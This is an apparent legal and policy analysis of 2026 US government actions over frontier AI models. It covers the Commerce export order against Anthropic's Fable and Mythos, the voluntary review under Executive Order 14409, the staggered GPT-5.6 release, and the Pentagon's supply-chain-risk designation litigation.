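Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items that exporters can check before shipping.

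BIS can bypass the list with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) connects this power to concerns about weapons of mass destruction and notes that Commerce has used it fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers that may be involved in weapons work, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere, including citizens of American allies.

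Early commentators had to guess which legal provisions Lutnick had used. Once Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, lawyers could see that there were two. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.
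- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code**, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for the order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign spies. But it finds no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

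The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, giving a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Canada. Permanent residents are exempt.

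### Weights, outputs and remote access

Whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order depends largely on what Anthropic would be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

Weights fit the law best, because whoever has them has the technology itself. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights would also have little effect on Fable's customers, who never receive the weights. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

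A more inventive theory is that the models' outputs are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But this doesn't obviously justify blocking harmless outputs. As Rozenshtein points out, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, so the legal question would again depend on the dispute over the jailbreak. Lutnick also didn't identify any controlled items that the outputs would help someone develop or use, and his letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves.

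Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet probably doesn't "release" it. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing about the technology.

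Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. The argument is good, though no court had tested it by the time the order ended.

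The House had already tried to close this gap in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. It acted because the controls have not traditionally applied to software or computing used over the internet, so a foreign company that couldn't buy a controlled chip could still rent time on one in a data centre. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

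Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS needed additional authority, though the letter to Anthropic relied on BIS already having it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and the Senate had not passed this one.

Even if access counts as an export, Anthropic might have had a defence, because the regulations exempt some widely distributed software. Sanctions law is not an easy alternative for the government. It already covers certain cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

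### Little rulemaking and little court review

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to publish draft rules and answer comments, and it lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The 2018 export law removes most of this protection. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and hearings (553 to 559) and on court review (701 to 706), with exceptions mainly for penalties.

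The exemption may also weaken the protection that *Loper Bright* gives developers against an agency's reading of a vague law. The Supreme Court based that decision on section 706, one of the provisions that don't apply to export orders. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute, but the second claim is hard to win without the usual review provisions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in effect.

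The export act itself requires interagency work and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. On June 18, 2026, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this requirement. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cancel this duty, but it makes the duty harder to enforce.

According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. He said the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The government can therefore impose a licence requirement with less review than it gives an application for a licence.

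This speed makes sense if a foreign intelligence service is about to exploit a model, because a month of public comment would defeat the purpose of the order and might reveal the flaw. But that reasoning supports a short emergency order better than one with no end date, like Lutnick's, which lasted eighteen days because he chose to withdraw it.

### Security or punishment?

Some critics saw the order as retaliation against Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

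Several facts point to a genuine security motive. The National Security Agency was concerned before the jailbreak. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to raise a false alarm. Anthropic had warned for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The order covered only Anthropic's two most capable models and ended after the company added a safeguard. A government that wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept them offline while the company prepared to go public.

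Officials' own comments are the best evidence of hostility. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that everybody had called Anthropic a "bad actor" and that those who had given it a chance felt betrayed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, an "attitude fix" might be enough. The administration also viewed Moussouris, the expert Anthropic had consulted, as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic's attitude and Moussouris's politics are irrelevant to whether Fable was dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, though Sacks and a White House official denied that it was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

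Another source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. This could be ordinary regulatory practice, since safety regulators often ask a manufacturer to recall a product and issue an order only if it refuses. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard that would have let them shut down any frontier model they chose.

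The lack of similar orders is hard to interpret. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the danger lay in what Amazon's researchers obtained, singling out Fable made no sense, because GPT-5.5 could do the same. If the danger lay in the stronger abilities behind Fable's safeguards, there may have been no comparable public model, in which case a fair official would also have issued only one order. The open letter's signatories denied that Mythos-class models were uniquely good at hacking. However, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 outperforms every other model at it, and an earlier Mythos was the first to complete both of the UK institute's simulated hacking ranges. That favours the government's explanation, as does its request two weeks later that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. But this was a request rather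 than an order, and the public record doesn't show whether the government would have issued an order if OpenAI had refused.

The government could have settled much of this by publishing its evaluation. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, or may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for such a capable model. If neither is true, Lutnick acted against the judgement of his own department's experts.

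Other central facts remain in dispute. Nolan found conflicting signs about whether the government had asked Amazon to examine Fable. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, but gave no evidence. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Accounts of whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw come from the two sides themselves.

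The most likely explanation is that officials had a real worry about Mythos, and that their distrust of Anthropic made them act faster and more bluntly than they would have against a company they liked. There is too little evidence to say how much each contributed. On August 3, 2026, five Democratic U.S. senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but they still had to ask what standards it used, which officials made the decision, and how a company could appeal.

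## Can a voluntary review work as a licence?

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, President Trump assured AI developers that they would not need a licence. His Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary review of models with dangerous hacking abilities. A voluntary review can still work as a licence if a developer expects to be worse off refusing than cooperating, and Anthropic's shutdown gave its rivals reason to expect that. OpenAI faced that choice within two weeks, when officials asked it to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6.

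### What the order provides

The order, published in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with AI models in Section 3. That section directed the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The definition doesn't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

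The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, makes the determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, but doesn't need their agreement. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also judges each model against it. The law firm Pillsbury reads the wording as covering individual models.

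The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it before everyone else. The government's access lasts up to 30 days, counted back from the release to trusted partners, although press accounts usually count from the public release. The text doesn't limit how long the model may stay with those partners, so a developer could give the government its 30 days and still wait months to release the model publicly. Earlier drafts reportedly had a review window of up to 90 days, according to Pillsbury.

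Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers only from officials using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, including the export controls that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also denies developers any right to enforce the order in court, so a company whose model the government held for 60 days could not sue under the order to enforce the 30-day limit. The order provides no appeal either.

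### A secret threshold and an unpublished framework

A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework had been finished by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The framework itself isn't classified, but the official said this didn't mean the government had to "broadcast" it. Only participating companies would get details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it by September 10.

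Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4, officials discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out.

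Forlini could not establish why the administration wanted secrecy. Security is a good reason for some of it. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched software flaws, or techniques that the NSA uses. Publishing the test would reveal these to attackers and let developers game it. A foreign intelligence service might learn from the passing score alone which attacks American agencies find hardest to stop.

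These reasons don't apply to the review's timetable, its confidentiality terms or the way officials choose trusted partners. Twenty-eight groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, made this distinction in a September 9 letter to Trump, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

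A secret threshold makes it hard to plan a release. Suppose a company intends to give a model to partners on September 17 and to the public on October 1. If it knows the model will be covered, it can give the government access on August 18 and keep both dates. If it finds out on September 10 and the government wants the full 30 days, the partners have to wait until October 10 and the public until October 24, a delay of 23 days. The company can reduce this risk by asking early, as the framework allows, but a model's abilities can change late in training. The law firm Ropes & Gray also notes that the criteria won't go through public comment.

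Contesting a finding is harder still. A developer would want to know which harness the testers used, how many attempts they made, whether the safeguards were on, and how its rivals scored under the same conditions. These details can decide the result, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, but the phrase "as appropriate" lets officials give one developer a full technical report and another only the conclusion.

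Officials could protect the test questions and still describe the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI does for its "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A description like this lets a developer judge roughly where it stands while revealing almost nothing to an attacker. The administration seems to have moved toward disclosing less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

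### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

The framework didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

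OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Altman wrote in a memo to staff the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The preview opened on June 26, and Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it had 20 partners.

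OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public, writing that it was starting with trusted partners at the government's request and had shared their participation with officials. It added that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, the company explained that it sent names and the government gave feedback. They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached OpenAI's own critical threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce one that worked. The government was therefore applying an unpublished threshold that was stricter than OpenAI's.

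CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. As proof, the official cited the June 2 order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. But Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from government leaders.

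GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, but he didn't describe them. He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

### When does a request become coercion?

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to do what no law requires. Much of it is legal. Officials may criticise a company, warn it about a danger and ask for its help. But the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech that they couldn't lawfully ban. Three Supreme Court cases contain most of the law on when persuasion becomes coercion.

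In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court reviewed the methods of a Rhode Island commission created to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The distributor stopped filling orders and returned unsold copies. The commission had no power to punish anyone, and the state argued that it only gave advice. The Court still found a system of informal censorship, because people don't lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

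In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, the New York financial regulator who supervised insurers, had offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show conduct that could reasonably be understood, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor decides the case, and a threat can be implicit.

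The Court didn't apply that test in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held by six votes to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they had to show that a particular official's pressure would probably cause a particular platform to restrict their posts in the future. That was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun before much of the alleged pressure.

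### Did the government coerce OpenAI?

The argument that the request was coercive rests mostly on context. When Altman spoke to Lutnick, Anthropic's two best models had been offline for twelve days because of a letter Lutnick had signed. The White House offices that made the request don't license or punish AI companies, but Rhode Island's commission had no such power either, and Lutnick had just shown that he could shut down a frontier model within hours, so he didn't need to mention it. Officials also controlled the customer list, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that the scope of the release was up to the company. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* adds a source's claim that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If an official did say that, the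 request was hardly voluntary.

A company in OpenAI's position could have had good reason to agree even if it thought a shutdown unlikely. Suppose agreeing costs 13 days of general sales, and refusing carries some chance of an export order lasting 180 days. Agreeing is cheaper if that chance is above 13/180, or about 7 percent. If the order were certain to end after 18 days, as Anthropic's did, the chance would have to exceed 72 percent. But in late June nobody outside the government knew when Anthropic's order would end, so a company couldn't count on a short one.

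Defenders of the government can reply that officials asked for a short delay and gave a security reason, and that OpenAI had its own reasons to agree. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Companies also restrict powerful models without being asked. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, and in September launched it first to a limited group of organisations in its own programme. The review of GPT-5.6 ended about when Altman had hoped and led to changes in the product. If any request from a government with power over a company counted as coercion, officials could hardly ask a bank, an airline or an AI developer for help in an emergency.

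That last point is strong, and it is why courts look at all the circumstances. The evidence on the four factors is divided. Lutnick had the power to punish OpenAI and had just used it on a rival. The public record contains no explicit threat and only one anonymous account of a warning. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but a company that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model would probably say so whether or not it was true. The private conversations between Altman and the officials would matter more than anything either side has published.

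Even proof of a threat might not be enough, because *Vullo* concerns threats meant to suppress speech. The officials were apparently worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer networks, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they objected to the views in its output. A court would also have to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech at all. OpenAI's legal claim would therefore have been uncertain, even though for thirteen days the review worked much like a licence, with customers needing the government's approval to use the model.

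### Why such cases rarely reach a judge

OpenAI would have had less trouble with standing than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because officials made the request to OpenAI itself. But it had little reason to sue, because a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the delay and would have antagonised the people reviewing its next model. In both *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the business under pressure gave in and somebody else sued, the publishers in the first case and the NRA in the second.

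A customer left off the list could try the same thing. It would have better evidence of causation than the *Murthy* plaintiffs had, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. But the customer would still have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have served it in June, and OpenAI might have chosen a limited preview anyway. By July 9 there was also nothing left for an injunction to stop. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate in time and is likely to happen again to the same party. That exception might help OpenAI more than a customer.

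Money damages are no easier to get. The NRA could seek them because a federal statute allows suits against state officials, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for retaliating against speech. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court in 2025 granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

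Secrecy adds to these problems. The *Murthy* plaintiffs had a record of more than 26,000 pages, including many emails from officials, and still couldn't connect the pressure to their own posts. A plaintiff challenging a review under Executive Order 14409 might face a classified threshold, classified test results and requests made by telephone.

Without court rulings, common practice may determine how voluntary the reviews are. Ropes & Gray predicted in June that broad participation could turn the framework into an expected standard, and that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure. Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In late September, six companies signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*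 that Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. These examples don't prove pressure, since companies may find cooperation useful, but they make a developer that refuses more conspicuous.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A formal licence would at least come with published criteria, a deadline and a written refusal that the applicant could appeal. It would also apply to every covered developer, including those that can now decline a review without consequences. The informal system is less of a burden for companies that officials trust, but it leaves other companies with less protection. The clearest test would be for a major developer to refuse a review and release its model anyway. If officials did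 nothing, the White House's description of the system as voluntary would look much more credible.

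## Can a government use security powers to punish an AI company's speech?

The First Amendment forbids American officials from punishing a company for its speech, even when they invoke national security. But the company must prove that its speech was the reason for the punishment, which is often difficult. In 2026, two federal courts examined the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its Claude models. One court found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, while the other found only a disagreement over a contract. The laws the Pentagon used contain no capability threshold, but they raise the same problem of discretion as a vague threshold because they let an official exclude a supplier by judging it a risk.

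### Two restrictions on the use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history, which is mostly undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

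In autumn 2025, while discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing but dropped most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. The Pentagon replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

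Both positions are reasonable. A commander who relies on a model in battle needs to know that it will work, and elected officials should decide how the country fights. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, and it can normally refuse to sell the product for a use it considers unsafe.

The dispute reached the press in January and February 2026. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

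The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" and announced the designation. He added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, which the company estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

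### Two laws against sabotage

Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws. Quartz (2026) reports that the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Core of the definition | Risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Risk that a supplier may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
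| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld 2–1 (September 25) |

Congress wrote Section 3252 because the Pentagon was buying computer equipment from a global industry and feared that suppliers would hide malicious code in it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but only after finding in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. It doesn't let him stop contractors from dealing with that supplier in their other business.

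The 2018 act is broader, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. It also has its own route to court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that an excluded company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on March 9.

On March 26 Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the Section 3252 designation and both social media directives while the case continued. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, made under the 2018 act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon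 could therefore keep excluding Claude under the 2018 act despite Lin's injunction.

### What a retaliation claim requires

A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The harm must be serious enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking. A company with no right to a government contract can still bring a claim, because officials may refuse to buy its product for many reasons, but not to punish the company for its opinions.

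The courts agreed on the first two elements. The government told Lin that the case involved a negotiation, not speech. She disagreed because Amodei had been arguing in public about how a government should use AI, a matter of public concern even though it was also the subject of a contract. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company.

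The remaining issue was causation. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's action. The government then had to prove that it *would* have taken the same action anyway, not just that it *could* have. So when officials have mixed motives, a genuine security concern doesn't excuse a punishment they wouldn't have imposed without the speech. In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao saw no causal connection between the speech and the exclusion, so the government didn't have to prove that it would have acted anyway.

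### One timeline, two readings

Each court looked for what had changed just before the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas concluded from this timing that the refusal, rather than the speech, was the cause.

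Lin reasoned the same way from different facts. The two restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. Nobody in government had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, so she saw the public criticism, rather than the restrictions, as the new development.

The timeline can't settle the matter, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a refusal and public criticism. The useful question is what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused privately and said nothing to the press. His ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because he issued it before Amodei's statement and demanded a contract term, not silence.

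The Pentagon's own explanation supports Lin. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. He gave several reasons for considering Anthropic a growing risk, including its contract terms and its questions about one military operation. But he also wrote that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which makes it hard to believe that its speech played no part.

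Katsas's account explains well why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but much less well why Trump banned Claude at agencies with no military role or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Katsas didn't have to explain those orders, because the case before him concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 act. Lin was judging all three measures, and the government's lawyers conceded to her that no statute authorised Hegseth's contractor boycott. The courts therefore disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. But part of the conflict is real, because Lin also found that speech had motivated the formal designation.

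### Does a company "manipulate" its own model?

Even if the Pentagon had no bad motive, it could exclude Anthropic only if the company met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. According to Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), the three appeals judges agreed that whether Anthropic met the definition under the 2018 act depended on the words "or otherwise manipulate".

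The majority gave "manipulate" its broad dictionary meaning, to operate or control something, whatever the purpose. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms permitted the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

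Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that turning a doorknob would count as manipulating it under the majority's definition. She thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limited "manipulate" to subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She found that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide whether Hegseth had retaliated.

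Henderson's reading fits the list better, because if "manipulate" means any control over how a product works, the words before it add very little. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind also count against the dictionary reading. The majority's definition would cover almost every AI developer, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The act requires a "significant" risk, but an official decides what is significant. The trade association CCIA warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the definition.

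The security argument for the majority is that a military can't fully inspect a model. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Training affects what a model will do in untested situations. A developer with strong views about war might train its next model to refuse more, and soldiers would discover this when they most needed the model's help.

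The evidence before Lin weakened this argument but did not refute it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see the Pentagon's prompts, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The refused requests that the government cited came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

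The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so only its distrust of Anthropic distinguished the company from its rivals.

Distrust can be a legitimate reason to change suppliers. If a company announces that its product will refuse certain orders, a customer can treat that as evidence about the product. A company's criticism of the customer in a newspaper is much weaker evidence that it plans sabotage, and if officials are allowed to rely on such criticism, they can label almost any critic a security risk.

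The ultimatum shows that Hegseth was willing to keep working with Anthropic if it signed. This is the government's strongest fact on retaliation, because it suggests that the contract mattered more to him than the company's criticism. But it also undermines the government's claim under Section 3252, which requires an adversary and a risk of subversion, since a saboteur would not be stopped by signing a contract. The majority's reading of the 2018 act avoids this problem because it counts the restrictions themselves as the risk.

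### How much did the judges defer?

Katsas described two frightening possibilities. A model with too many restrictions could fail during an operation, and one with too few could pick the wrong target for a lethal strike. He concluded that the president and the defence secretary must balance those risks. Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on security. But she quoted a Supreme Court ruling that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and she found no evidence of planned sabotage that she could defer to.

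She could reach that conclusion without deciding how the military should use AI, because Section 3252 and the Pentagon's own regulations had set out steps for Hegseth to follow:

- **Risk assessment.** The regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.
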